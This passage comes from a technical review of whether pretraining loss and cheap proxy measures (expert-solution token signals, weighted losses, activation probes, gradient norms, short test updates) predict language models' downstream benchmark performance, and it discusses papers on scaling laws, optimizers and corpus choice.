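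Within a model family, pretraining loss falls predictably as compute increases, so the same scatter should appear when loss replaces compute. A link function from pretraining loss to accuracy will then be less precise than one from pretraining loss to the loss on correct answers.

### Changing the architecture, the tokenizer and the corpus

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) tested the first stage by changing one part of the training setup at a time. They compared more than 6,000 checkpoints, including some from their own runs of Llama, a transformer, and Mamba, a state-space model that carries a running summary of the text forward instead of using attention. Their own models had about 420 million parameters, and each was trained on FineWeb-Edu, C4 (general web text) or a version of the Pile without copyrighted material. They measured ability by test loss,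 the average loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions.

For each recipe, the test loss followed a shifted power law of the validation loss, a form that Brandfonbrener and colleagues had proposed in 2024:

$$L_{\text{test}}\approx K\,(L_{\text{val}}-E_{\text{val}})^{\kappa}+E_{\text{test}}$$

The two *E*'s are the lowest losses that models from this recipe can reach on the two kinds of text. If κ is 0.8, halving the excess validation loss cuts the excess test loss to about 57% of its previous value. The formula is a link function as the term is used here, and the experiment checks whether *K*, κ and the *E*'s change with the recipe.

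Losses from models with different tokenizers must be converted before they can be compared, because a tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces makes each prediction harder but needs fewer predictions. Dividing the loss by ln 2 and by the average number of bytes per token converts it to bits per byte, which is comparable across tokenizers. A loss of 2.0 with four bytes per token is 0.72 bits per byte, and a loss of 2.3 with five bytes per token is 0.66, so the second model fits the text better despite its higher loss.

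Changing the training corpus moved the curve a lot, changing the tokenizer moved it a little, and changing the architecture hardly moved it. Model size, the length of text the model reads at once, the learning rate and its schedule, and weight decay had negligible effects. Four of the models that Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained illustrate the difference. All four reached a loss of about 3.3 on FineWeb-Edu text.

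| Model | Training corpus | Loss on FineWeb-Edu | Test loss, HellaSwag | Test loss, MMLU | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | Pile | 3.32 | 3.23 | 4.51 | 4.70 |
| Llama | Pile | 3.32 | 3.26 | 4.46 | 4.68 |
| Mamba | C4 | 3.31 | 2.94 | 5.04 | 4.75 |
| Llama | C4 | 3.29 | 2.95 | 5.33 | 4.78 |

On HellaSwag, switching the architecture changes the test loss by at most 0.03, while switching the corpus changes it by about 0.3 in favour of C4. On MMLU, the corpus matters even more, but the Pile does better. The two corpora's averages over five tests differ by only 0.1 because these effects largely cancel. An engineer who looked only at the averages would wrongly conclude that, once the pretraining loss is known, knowing the corpus doesn't help predict results on HellaSwag or MMLU.

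The architectures matched less closely on FineWeb-Edu itself. A Mamba and a Llama model trained on it both reached a validation loss of 2.90, but their average test losses were 3.88 and 4.04. Some pretrained models from other developers also did not fit the curve, possibly because they use the same weights to read tokens and to predict them.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that engineers can choose the architecture and settings for efficiency and should concentrate on the data. Their evidence on optimizers is thin, however, because they left out the runs with plain Adam, which generally failed to converge, and compared only settings of AdamW, a variant of Adam with a different form of weight decay.

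Test loss is also a weaker measure of capability than a benchmark score. Mamba trained on FineWeb-Edu never did better than chance on ARC Challenge, yet its test loss followed the power law as well there as on any other benchmark. A stable test loss curve therefore does not show that two models with the same validation loss have the same abilities, because going from test loss to accuracy adds the scatter that Schaeffer and colleagues described.

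### Repeated and paraphrased text

Developers who run short of new text can repeat what they have or train on paraphrases of it. Both change the training recipe, and repetition also makes the training loss misleading, because the model has already seen the text. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, trained models with 14 to 600 million parameters on samples of the Dolma 3 corpus and measured their validation loss on 5 million documents kept out of training. Some models trained on the text once, some trained on it up to 64 times, and some also trained on paraphrases that another language model had written as questions, mathematics problems, FAQs or tables.

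Their fitted law expresses how much the extra text helps. For a model with *N* parameters, *D* tokens of new text and *D*′ tokens of repeated or paraphrased text,

$$L = E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{(D+\eta D')^{\beta}}$$

where η, between 0 and 1, is the value of an extra token relative to a new one. It falls as the model or the corpus grows. With their fitted constants, a 100-million-parameter model that reads 2 billion tokens four times gets about as much out of them as it would from 7 billion new tokens, and its loss falls from about 3.96 to 3.33.

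The recipe thus has a large effect on the loss a model reaches. But when Qin and colleagues plotted downstream results against validation loss, runs of every size and strategy fell on one curve. This held for average accuracy on five tests, including HellaSwag and reading comprehension, and for average loss on the correct answers to harder tests such as GSM8K, where small models score near chance. Qin and colleagues call validation loss a "sufficient statistic" for downstream capability, meaning that it screens off model size and training strategy.

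Paraphrasing the training text is a more demanding test than changing model size, because it alters the text's style. But the paraphrases' content came from the same documents, and all runs used one architecture and AdamW. The curves also average over several tests, which can hide opposite effects, as it did for C4 and the Pile. The result supports using the loss to compare ways of extending one corpus, but not to compare two corpora.

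### Eighteen predictable tasks out of 46

In *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks* (2024), Gadre and colleagues trained models on several corpora and tested them on 46 tasks. They reported that scores on individual tasks could be hard to predict, but that the average over dozens of tasks followed a clear trend. Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined the individual tasks in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) and found that only 18 of the 46 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell, meaning that the score was roughly linear in a simple transformation of the loss, such as its exponential.

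Scores on the other 28 tasks were irregular. On some, they got worse as the loss fell, or improved and then got worse. On others, they were too noisy to fit, had no trend, or jumped. The average over all tasks hides these cases, so it is useful to an engineer who wants a generally better model but not to a safety team watching one ability.

Lourie and colleagues also found that the choice of validation text can reverse a comparison of training corpora. They compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, a more varied mixture. On CoQA, a conversational question-answering test, RedPajama looked better when they measured loss on C4 text, and C4 looked better when they measured it on a collection of 100 programming languages. On HellaSwag, the two corpora gave the same curve with loss on C4, but C4 looked much better with loss on code.

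A hypothetical example of two training recipes, one using web text and the other using web text and code, shows how this can happen.

| Checkpoint | Loss on web text | Loss on code | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web recipe, earlier | 2.6 | 2.1 | 52% |
| Web recipe, final | 2.5 | 2.0 | 55% |
| Mixed recipe, earlier | 3.1 | 2.0 | 40% |
| Mixed recipe, final | 2.6 | 1.2 | 57% |

At a web loss of 2.6, the mixed recipe scores 57% and the web recipe 52%. At a code loss of 2.0, the web recipe scores 55% and the mixed recipe 40%. Each checkpoint's benchmark score is the same in both comparisons, but the choice of validation text changes which checkpoints have equal loss. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that changing the training corpus moves the curve whichever validation text they used. This is compatible with the reversal, since the curve can move up on one text and down on another.

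A flat or irregular curve can also come from the design of the test or the choice of models. Ten of the 46 tasks appear in another study of training corpora, by Magnusson and colleagues, and Lourie and colleagues evaluated 200 of that study's checkpoints on the same validation text. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in the data from Gadre and colleagues, who gave the models fewer answer choices, but rose smoothly for the Magnusson checkpoints. Those checkpoints showed no trend on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ because they covered too narrow a range of losses.

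### Equal loss and unequal results

Even models trained on the same corpus to the same pretraining loss can differ in downstream performance. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2022) compared models with equal loss that differed in number of training steps, size or training algorithm. Downstream accuracy kept rising after the loss had stopped improving. Larger models also did better at the same loss, with linear probe performance improving by 6.9%, 4.5% and 2.0% on text generated by a formal grammar, a hidden Markov model (a simple random process with hidden states) and the language model OPT, respectively. Changing the training algorithm could lower downstream performance without changing the loss or the architecture.

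This conflicts with the finding that size doesn't matter at equal loss, but the conditions differ in two ways. Du and colleagues point out that the theory behind the 2022 results applies to models close to the lowest possible loss, and large language models are usually far from it. The 2022 experiments also measured what a model could do after additional training on top of it, while Du and colleagues measured what it could do when prompted. Two models can give nearly the same predictions on ordinary text and still have different internal representations, which a probe can access.

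The optimizer called Nexus is a harder case, because it changes ordinary benchmark scores at ordinary losses. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nexus*, start from the observation that the loss is an average over many sources of text, such as web pages, mathematics and code. Two models can have the same average, one because it sits between the sources' separate optimal settings and the other because those settings lie close together. Chen and colleagues model each source's loss as a quadratic with the same curvature *a*, and suppose that new tasks come from the same distribution as the *K* training sources. If σ² is the spread of the optimal settings, the expected loss on a new task exceeds the expected training loss by

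$$\frac{a}{K}\,\sigma^2$$

With 50 sources, *a* = 1 and a training loss of 1.60, the expected loss on the new task is 1.62 if the spread is 1 and 1.61 if it is 0.5.

To pull the optimal parameter settings together, Nexus takes several small steps in sequence on a copy of the model, each on a different batch, and passes the total displacement to an ordinary optimizer as if it were a gradient. Because each step's gradient depends on the previous steps, the updates on average favor settings where the gradients of different batches point the same way. At such settings, a step that helps one source helps the others more. This follows from the same first-order identity that links a loss gradient to the change in a capability.

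On a 3-billion-parameter model, Nexus with AdamW reached a pretraining validation loss of 1.602, compared with 1.606 for AdamW alone. Its average score on eight benchmarks was 40.3%, compared with 37.1%. The 0.004 difference in loss is far too small to explain the 3.2-point gap in scores. When Chen and colleagues gave AdamW a different learning-rate schedule, its loss fell by 0.080 and its average score rose by 3.9 points, or about 49 points per unit of loss. At that rate, a 0.004 drop in loss corresponds to 0.2 points, and AdamW would need a loss about 0.065 lower to match Nexus's score.

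Gains on individual benchmarks were less consistent. The largest was 15 points on GSM8K, from 44% to 59%. With twice as much training text, the GSM8K gain was 8 points, and with the other schedule AdamW scored one point higher than Nexus. The average gain across the eight benchmarks varied less, at 3.2, 3.7 and 2.4 points in these three comparisons. Chen and colleagues relied mainly on an in-house corpus because the public ones contained some of the test questions, so other teams can't repeat the main experiment exactly.

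The loss on a second validation text, held out and from outside the training mixture, would have reflected part of the difference. Nexus lowered this loss by 0.012. With the other schedule, AdamW gained 3.9 points and its loss on this text fell by 0.047. At that rate, a drop of 0.012 corresponds to about 1 point, a third of Nexus's gain. Together with the pretraining loss, this second loss would come closer to screening off the optimizer.

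Muon, an optimizer that equalizes the size of its updates in different directions of each weight matrix, reached a pretraining loss 0.029 lower than AdamW's and an average score 2.3 points higher. When Chen and colleagues plotted the average loss on the benchmarks against the pretraining loss, the curves for Muon and AdamW almost coincided. A version of AdamW that normalized its gradients as Nexus does, but without Nexus's sequence of steps, also followed the AdamW curve. Changing the optimizer therefore doesn't generally move the link function, but an optimizer designed to change the solution at a given loss apparently can.

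### How the findings fit together

Lourie, first author on the sceptical 2025 paper, has since adopted the optimistic result. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) call it the perplexity-capability correspondence. It holds that models trained on the same data have the same capabilities if they have the same perplexity, which is *e* raised to the loss. They cite Mayilvahanan and colleagues for this result and assume it when they use small models to choose between architectures. For example, they compare two positions for the transformer's normalization layers by the loss that each reaches as models grow. The assumption lets them draw conclusions about capability from the loss. They limit their method to research that holds the data fixed and expect research on data to need other techniques.

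Comparing only models trained on the same data removes the reversals between C4 and RedPajama, but not the 28 irregular tasks, which are irregular even when the data are fixed. Most of these tasks are still compatible with the correspondence between loss and score. If scores fall and then rise as the loss improves, and every model follows the same U-shaped curve, then models with equal loss still have equal scores. An engineer could use the measured curve to predict a score, but could not extend it to lower losses or assume that a model with lower loss scores higher. The noisy tasks are harder to reconcile with the correspondence. On these tasks, models with nearly equal loss get different scores, either because the test is imprecise or because something other than the loss affects the score.

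In the terminology of surrogate endpoints, pretraining loss screens off the training recipe among models that share their data, so once the loss is known, the recipe gives no further information about benchmark scores. A predictable scaling law means that the link function from loss to score has a simple, monotone shape. A stand-in for benchmarks can screen off the recipe even when its link function lacks that shape.

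| What differed between the runs | Does the loss screen it off? | What happens to the link function |
|---|---|---|
| Model size and amount of text | nearly, in prompted tests | one curve, with thresholds on some tests |
| Architecture and tokenizer | mostly, for test loss | small shifts |
| Repetition and paraphrase of one corpus | yes, for averages over tests | one curve |
| Training corpus | no | large shifts that depend on the test and the validation text |
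| Format of the test | not applicable, since the test itself has changed | the shape can change |
| AdamW or Muon | nearly, for test loss | almost the same curve |
| AdamW with or without Nexus | no | average scores about 3 points higher |

Lourie and colleagues also assume a stronger correspondence than their cited evidence supports. Mayilvahanan and colleagues compared architectures at matched test losses, not matched abilities, and still found gaps. Du and colleagues and Qin and colleagues each matched scores, but only within one family of models. Models from different developers usually differ in their data too, and Patel and colleagues (2026) found that the loss is only a weak guide to ranking models from different families.

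Comparing recipes by loss also requires tuning each one with equal effort. Lourie and colleagues trained models with 4 to 268 million parameters and could not see the usual relationship between size and loss when they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings per size. The relationship was clear but imprecise with 64 combinations, and accurate with 256. If one architecture happens to have better settings than the other, the difference in loss is real for those two models but isn't a property of the architectures.

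### Optimizers and thresholds

Researchers have not settled how much the optimizer matters. The overlapping curves for Muon and AdamW suggest that it matters little, as do the AdamW settings that made no difference in the experiments by Mayilvahanan and colleagues. The results for Nexus and for the training algorithms in the 2022 experiments suggest that it matters more. Du and colleagues list optimizers among the factors they did not study. When Chen and colleagues combined Nexus with Muon, Nexus slowed Muon down, and the combination scored lower than Nexus with AdamW. An independent team could help settle the question by training models with several optimizers to the same loss on a public corpus without test questions, using several random seeds for each optimizer, and comparing the scores.

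The question matters most to engineers who are trying to improve the optimizer. A team that selected optimizers by validation loss would have chosen Muon and seen almost no reason to prefer Nexus over AdamW, but Nexus and Muon were about equally good by average benchmark score.

Du and colleagues define an ability as emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. Lourie and colleagues also count sudden breakthroughs among their irregular tasks. The other open question is why four quite different tests share a loss threshold of 2.2. Du and colleagues suggest that these tests are simply harder than the other eight. The threshold depends on the corpus and the tokenizer, so a developer can't apply one model family's threshold to another.

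Because models of different sizes share a curve, a developer can find some thresholds in advance by training a smaller model with the same recipe until it reaches the loss expected of the large model. This works only down to the lowest loss the smaller model can reach. Under the law that Qin and colleagues fitted, a model with 100 million parameters can't get below a loss of about 2.47 however much text it trains on, while one with 600 million can approach 2.02. If an ability first appeared at a loss of 2.2 on that corpus, the smaller model would never show it.

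## Cheap readings from one forward or backward pass

Within a fixed recipe, the loss on general text tracks average benchmark scores well, but this relationship no longer holds when the training corpus changes, and a rare ability barely affects the loss. A full benchmark measures the ability itself but takes much longer. A middle option is to run the model once over text chosen for one kind of task and compute a statistic from its predictions, activations or gradients. Most of these readings take minutes, because the model doesn't have to write any answers.

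### Scoring a model on someone else's solution

Two models may both fail every problem in a mathematics competition even though one is much closer to solving them. An engineer could look for this difference by giving each model a worked solution and having it predict every next token. The better model may give a high probability to the crucial steps, given the earlier ones.

Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) built 80 signals on this idea in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*. They started with ten measures of how well the model's predictions at each token match the expert's solution.

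| Measure at one token | Definition |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −ln of the probability given to the expert's token |
| Top-*k* accuracy (*k* = 1, 2, 3, 5; four measures) | 1 if the expert's token is among the model's *k* likeliest, otherwise 0 |
| Entropy | how widely the model spreads its probability, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 |
| Rank | the position of the expert's token in the model's ordering |
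| Reciprocal rank | 1 divided by the rank |
| Margin | probability of the model's first choice minus that of the expert's token |
| Wrong confidence | probability of the model's first choice if it differs from the expert's token, otherwise 0 |

Each measure is then averaged over the solution under one of eight weightings. A token's weight can be constant, the probability *p* that the model gave it, 1 − *p*, the model's entropy, 1 − entropy, the token's frequency in the expert solutions, or 1 − frequency. The eighth weighting favours tokens whose loss is close to the average for the solution. If *m* is the measure and *w* the weight at token *t*, the signal is

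$$\Phi=\pm\,\frac{\sum_t w_t\,m_t}{\sum_t w_t}$$

with the sign chosen so that higher values should mean a better model.

For example, two models might have the same entropies, 0.1, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.2, on a four-token solution. Each model's first choice matches the expert's at three of the four positions, so both have a plain top-1 accuracy of 75%. Model A misses the third token, where it is least certain, and model B misses the second. Weighted by entropy, A's accuracy is 40% and B's is 90%.

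Patel and colleagues use only the last 1,000 tokens of each solution, which worked better than using the whole text. They use other language models as experts and keep solutions that end in a wrong answer, because a developer's experts would also make mistakes. Computing the signals takes under five minutes, while generating answers to a benchmark of 100 problems takes about two hours for each random seed.

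### Ranking 18 models on six hard benchmarks

The first test ranked 18 reasoning models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters on six benchmarks of competition mathematics, programming and advanced academic questions. The models came from six families and had different kinds of post-training. Three other open models wrote the expert solutions.

Patel and colleagues fitted their rankers on four benchmarks and tested them on the other two, for all 15 ways of splitting the six. Each fit used a random 60% of the models. The most flexible linear ranker learns one weight for each of the 80 signals, to make the weighted sum order pairs of models as their benchmark scores do.

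| Ranking method | Mean rank correlation on held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|
| rBridge | 0.33 |
| Loss on general web text | 0.36 |
| Best single signal | 0.54 |
| Best combination of three signals | 0.78 |
| Learned weights on all 80 signals | 0.81 |

rBridge, a method that Koh and colleagues proposed, is the loss on an expert solution with each token weighted by the probability that the expert model gave it. Its low correlation suggests that relevant text is not enough, and the plain loss on expert solutions points the same way. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, its correlation with accuracy had a strength of 0.27, compared with 0.52 for the loss on web text.

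No single signal works everywhere. Even the best one, which Patel and colleagues chose in hindsight using all the scores, reached only 0.62. Their procedure most often picked top-1 accuracy weighted by 1 − frequency. They attribute this to the signal's emphasis on rare tokens, such as technical terms and key numbers. But if frequency means a token's share of the text, even a token that makes up 5% of the text has a weight of 0.95, so this signal is nearly the same as plain top-1 accuracy.

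The correlation of 0.81 needs some qualification. Patel and colleagues fit 80 weights to about 44 scores, from about 11 models on four benchmarks. They then measured the correlation on all 18 models, so the benchmarks were new but most of the models had been used in the fit. When they fit on only one benchmark, the correlation fell to between 0.36 and 0.70. Both baselines are also based on loss. Parameter count would have been a natural third baseline, since the largest model is more than 100 times the size of the smallest.

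The choice of experts may have helped too. Half of the 18 models are built on Qwen3, and one of the three experts is a Qwen3 model, so agreement with the expert's tokens could partly reflect a shared way of writing. A developer could also raise the signal by training on the expert's solutions, even if the model solved no more problems afterward.

### Choosing a training corpus with tiny models

Pretraining loss and the near-chance benchmark scores of tiny models are both poor guides for choosing a corpus. Magnusson and colleagues built DataDecide to study this problem. It contains 25 corpora, with small models and a billion-parameter model trained on each. The billion-parameter models' average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests determines the correct ranking of the corpora.

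Patel and colleagues ranked 25 corpora using signals computed on models with 4 to 90 million parameters, from solutions written by an expert model, Llama 3.3 70B. Decision accuracy is the share of the 300 pairs of corpora that a method puts in the right order. Top-5 accuracy weighted by token frequency exceeded 85% decision accuracy with about 1/100,000 of the compute needed to train the large model. Ranking by the small models' benchmark scores needed more than a tenth of the large model's training compute to match this, roughly 10,000 times as much. Weighted top-5 accuracy also beat rBridge at nearly every budget. It needs only the expert's text, so the expert can be a person or a model whose probabilities are private.

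At 85% accuracy, up to 45 pairs are in the wrong order, presumably including many whose large models scored almost the same. That accuracy is also for the best of 80 signals, which Patel and colleagues say they selected post hoc, so a team that had to choose a signal in advance should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

The signal that worked best for ranking the 18 models was different from the winning signal. The best three-signal combination for ranking gives frequency-weighted top-5 accuracy a negative weight, so once the other two signals are known, agreeing with the expert on common words lowers a model's score. An engineer therefore can't use a signal for a new kind of decision without checking it again.

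### Forecasting the end of a run

The third test follows the pretraining run of Olmo 3 7B. Patel and colleagues first extrapolated the signals themselves by fitting the curve *a* − *bt*^(−*c*), where *t* is the training step, to checkpoints up to step 350,000 and predicting their values at step 1.3 million. The average error was 3% of the signal's range over training.

They then predicted accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests. This also requires a link function, so for each test they fitted a curve from the signal to accuracy, using checkpoints up to step 80,000. They evaluated the curve at step 1.4 million, about 18 times as far into training. The table compares its error, in percentage points, with the errors of two other predictors, the loss on web text and the number of steps.

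| Test | Expert-text signal | Loss | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.4 | 2.3 | 12.9 |
| ARC Challenge | 2.2 | 13.1 | 7.1 |
| ARC Easy | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Average over all ten | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

The expert-text signal halved the average error but gave the best prediction on only five of the ten tests. Patel and colleagues call it comparable on the others, which overstates its accuracy on ARC Easy and OpenBookQA. The signal's advantage is that it avoids the largest errors.

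The comparison also tests the link function more than it tests a forecast. From their description, Patel and colleagues appear to evaluate the fitted curve using the signal's actual value at the final checkpoint. An engineer at step 80,000 would have to extrapolate the signal too, adding that error to the curve's own, whereas the number of steps is known in advance. As Patel (2026) points out in *Forecasting How Good a Language Model Will Be*, the engineer also needs benchmark scores from early in the run. All of these results come from one run of one model, and each test used a different signal.

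### Reweighting the validation loss

Another approach keeps the loss but changes how much each token counts. In the sentence "Each house has 3 × 2 = 6 windows", predicting "6" takes arithmetic, while predicting "windows" takes only ordinary language. Suppose model A has a loss of 3.0 on "6" and 1.0 on "windows", and model B has the reverse. Both average 2.0. With a weight of 0.9 on "6" and 0.1 on "windows", A's loss is 2.8 and B's is 1.2, which better reflects their arithmetic ability.

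Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, learn such weights from benchmark scores. A small language model reads each validation text, and one added layer turns its activations into a weight for every token. The weighted loss *C* of each candidate model then goes through a link function

$$\text{accuracy}=\gamma+\frac{1-\gamma}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-\beta)}}$$

where γ is the accuracy of guessing. The fit alternates between two steps. It holds the token weights fixed and finds the α and β that best reproduce the candidates' benchmark scores, then holds the curve fixed and adjusts the weights to reduce the remaining error. Before any of this, Ge and colleagues spread each token's loss evenly over its characters and add it up again under a common tokenizer, so that models with different tokenizers are comparable.

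They used 550 texts and more than 50 open models, and they fitted on the smaller models and tested on larger ones. The table gives typical errors in points of accuracy, calculated as the square root of their mean squared errors.

| Benchmark | Weighted loss | Plain loss on the same texts | Loss on the correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 3.8 | 15.5 | 18.2 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 4.8 | 24.1 | 28.8 |
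| GSM8K | 7.9 | 27.3 | 31.4 |
| HellaSwag | 6.7 | 5.6 | 18.2 |

The weights make a large difference except on HellaSwag, where the plain loss does better. That is plausible because HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most likely continuation of a text, which is similar to what the loss measures. The loss on the correct answers follows pretraining loss closely when the corpus is fixed, but it is the worst predictor across model families. Ge and colleagues attribute this to its sensitivity to differences in pretraining data.

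In a second experiment, they trained two series of their own models on different mixtures of the same sources. The weighted loss predicted scores in the test series to within about 3 points on five benchmarks and 6.4 points on GSM8K. But the fit included checkpoints from the first 50,000 steps of both series, so this was not a test on entirely new mixtures.

The weights partly overfit the models used for calibration. On MMLU, the error was 0.5 points for those models and 3.8 for the larger test models. Using a different set of validation texts raised the error on BBH from 6.3 points to 14.

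### Probes that predict success from activations

Liu, Lun and colleagues cut the evaluation of a checkpoint from about an hour to three minutes with probes that use the model's activations instead of its predictions. Their best probe is a small transformer that runs alongside the language model. Each of its layers receives the activations of the language model's corresponding layer, and its last layer outputs the probability that the language model will answer the question correctly. To train the probe, they sample eight answers to each training question at one checkpoint, grade them, and fit the probe to the share that are correct.

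The metric is the area under the ROC curve, which here is the probability that a question the model usually gets right receives a higher prediction than one it usually gets wrong. Guessing gives 0.5. On a checkpoint from around the middle of Olmo 3 7B's pretraining, the probe averaged 0.79 over six benchmarks, ranging from 0.67 on MMLU to 0.92 on HumanEval, a programming test with only 64 questions in the test portion. A prediction from the loss and a simple linear probe both reached 0.58. Using only half of the model's layers, the probe averaged 0.77.

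A probe trained at step 200,000 kept working as the language model's training went on, scoring 0.76 on that checkpoint and 0.75 on the final one. The score of a second design, which slightly adjusts the language model's own weights, fell from 0.67 to 0.57 over the same period, probably because those weights had changed.

A probe can rank questions well and still miss a model's improvement during training. Suppose a probe has learned only which questions are hard, and at every checkpoint it predicts 0.7 for each easy question and 0.3 for each hard one. If the model always does better on the easy questions, the probe ranks the two groups correctly. But with equal numbers of easy and hard questions, its average prediction stays at 0.5 even if the model's true success rate rises from 40% to 60%. Good ranking at later checkpoints is therefore weak evidence that the probe tracks improvement. Comparing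 the probe's average prediction with the benchmark score at each checkpoint would be a better test.

### The gradient at the output layer

Wu and Summa (2026), in *No Validation, No Problem*, take a reading from a backward pass, and they need no expert text. The last layer of an image classifier multiplies a vector of features by a weight matrix *W* to get a score for each class. For a batch of *B* labelled training images, the gradient of the loss with respect to *W* is

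$$g=\frac1B\,(P-Y)\,Z^{\top}$$

where *P* holds the predicted probabilities, *Y* the correct labels and *Z* the features. Because the computation stops at the last layer, it adds far less than 0.1% to the cost of a pass through the data.

For a single image, the norm of *g* is the size of the prediction error times the length of the feature vector. Suppose there are two classes and the feature vector is (3, 4), which has length 5. If the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.6, the errors are −0.4 and 0.4, and the norm is 0.57 × 5 ≈ 2.8. At a probability of 0.9, the norm is about 0.7. In a batch, gradients from different images can cancel. For example, two identical images with opposite labels, both predicted at 50%, give a gradient of zero but a loss of 0.69. A small gradient therefore shows that small changes to the last layer would barely change the loss on these data, but the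 predictions may still be inaccurate.

The norm also fails the invariance condition. If the features shrink by half and the weights double, the predictions stay the same but the norm halves. Wu and Summa offer two corrections, dividing the norm by the size of the features or by the size of the weights. The first removes this effect. The second makes it worse, because the reading then falls to a quarter of its original value, though they found it more stable among ResNets, a family of image classifiers.

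Across 25 classifiers, the norm's correlation with accuracy averaged −0.85. Wu and Summa smooth the norm over the last 80 steps and pick the checkpoint where it is lowest. With the same settings for all seven architectures, the chosen checkpoint was on average 4.2 points less accurate than the best one available. Tuning the settings for each architecture reduced the gap to 1.1 points, but tuning requires validation accuracy, which the method was meant to avoid.

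The norm does not rank models across architectures. In a mixed pool, its rank correlation with performance was −0.08, which is essentially zero. For diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, the relationship reversed, and larger gradients went with better images. In that setting, Wu and Summa's rules came slightly closer to the best checkpoint than taking the last one or the one with the lowest loss. All of their experiments use image models, so whether the method works for language models is unknown. It would need no extra labels there, because the next token is the label.

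*From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares three ways to choose a checkpoint from a finished supervised fine-tuning run, based on the accuracy of generated answers, the validation loss, or agreement between checkpoints. The agreement method picks the checkpoint whose answers most often match the most common answer among all the checkpoints. It needs prompts but no correct answers, and it can reward a mistake that most checkpoints share. It also requires generating answers and waiting until training ends, so it cannot inform decisions during the run.

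### The benchmark returns at calibration

Most of these methods avoid running a benchmark at every checkpoint, but few avoid benchmark scores altogether.

| Reading | What it needs besides the run | Where benchmark scores come in |
|---|---|---|
| Output-layer gradient norm | nothing, if the training data have labels | only to tune its settings |
| Expert-text signal for choosing a corpus | expert solutions | to pick one signal out of 80 |
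| Expert-text ranking of models | expert solutions | other tasks, for some of the models |
| Expert-text forecast of accuracy | expert solutions | early checkpoints of the same run |
| Capability Salience Vector | 550 texts | dozens of other models |
| Activation probe | task questions and a way to grade answers | thousands of graded answers from one checkpoint |

One can object that a signal fitted to benchmark scores is only an indirect way of reading the benchmark, so it shares the benchmark's faults. It also requires an existing test for the ability, or at least for similar ones, which is a problem for new and dangerous abilities.

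Training the probes requires the benchmark only once, not at every step. Their training questions on the six benchmarks require about 236,000 graded answers, while scoring one checkpoint on the test questions requires about 140,000. If the answers are equally long, collecting the labels takes as much generation as about 1.7 ordinary evaluations, and each later reading takes a small fraction of one. For models that write long chains of reasoning, Liu and colleagues measured a 232-fold speedup per checkpoint.

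The expert-text ranking goes further because it needs no scores on the target task. A safety team could have specialists write solutions to a hazardous task without building an environment in which a model could attempt it. That is an advantage over a benchmark, but Patel and colleagues tested the ranking only on academic and programming questions, not on tasks in which a model acts over many steps.

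Calibrating once is enough only if the link function stays the same. The evidence for this covers later checkpoints of one run for the probes, larger models for the Capability Salience Vector, and new benchmarks for the expert-text ranking. A new optimizer or a new kind of post-training could change the link function, and an engineer would discover this only by running the benchmark again. It is sensible to take the reading often, run the benchmark occasionally, and refit when the reading no longer predicts the benchmark score.

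Calibration also can't add information that the scores lack. Fitting a signal to the scores pushes it towards the same value for checkpoints with equal scores, even if they would respond differently to further training and their activations or token probabilities would have distinguished them.

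## Short test updates from a saved checkpoint

Passive measurements of a checkpoint, such as its loss, do not determine how it will respond to further training. When control engineers can't open a machine, they apply known inputs, record the responses, and use them to predict how it will react to other inputs. Suppose two loaded carts look identical under their covers. A push of known strength moves the lighter one faster, so the engineer can predict how each will react to a harder push. But a forward push won't reveal a wheel that jams when the cart moves sideways, so the engineer also needs to push sideways.

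In a test update, the researcher briefly trains a copy of a language model's checkpoint. They measure the copy's abilities before and after this training, discard the copy, and continue the real run from the original.

### The same update in different models

Mian Wang's *Training, learning and inference* gives a reason to expect short test updates from a saved checkpoint to be informative. In its thirteen nanoGPT runs, states matched on loss, accuracy or step count later developed different abilities, as did some pairs matched on the margin by which the right answer to a question beat the strongest wrong one. Step count fails because it keeps rising while updates are paused and the model does not change. Three such pauses delayed an ability by 1,800, 800 and 1,100 steps.

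Wang then swapped updates between matched states. The same change to the weights affected the two models' answers differently. The first-order identity for one update predicts this, because the effect depends on the capability's gradient, which differs between models.

The earlier history of a run seemed to matter only through its present state. Once Wang knew the current margin, how the update bore on the question, and the weights and optimizer memory, records of the earlier run did not reliably improve predictions. With this information Wang predicted the effect of single updates, using the formula

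$$\text{new margin}\approx\text{margin}+\text{slope along the update}+\tfrac12\,\text{curvature along the update}$$

If the right answer trails by 0.3, the slope adds 0.5 and the curvature term subtracts 0.1, the new margin is 0.1 and the model should now answer correctly. On runs not used to develop the formula, it was right in 4,652 of 5,088 cases (91%). It was also right for 84% of the questions that changed from wrong to right. It needs the finished update and the test question, so it predicts only one step ahead.

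### Four standard episodes and 25 numbers

Liu, Zhou and Wang wanted to make predictions about training before it starts, on a model family their predictor has never seen. They used five families of instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They made three short training runs in each family and saved nine checkpoints per run, for a total of 135 across the five families. The runs trained only a small add-on to each model and left the original weights fixed.

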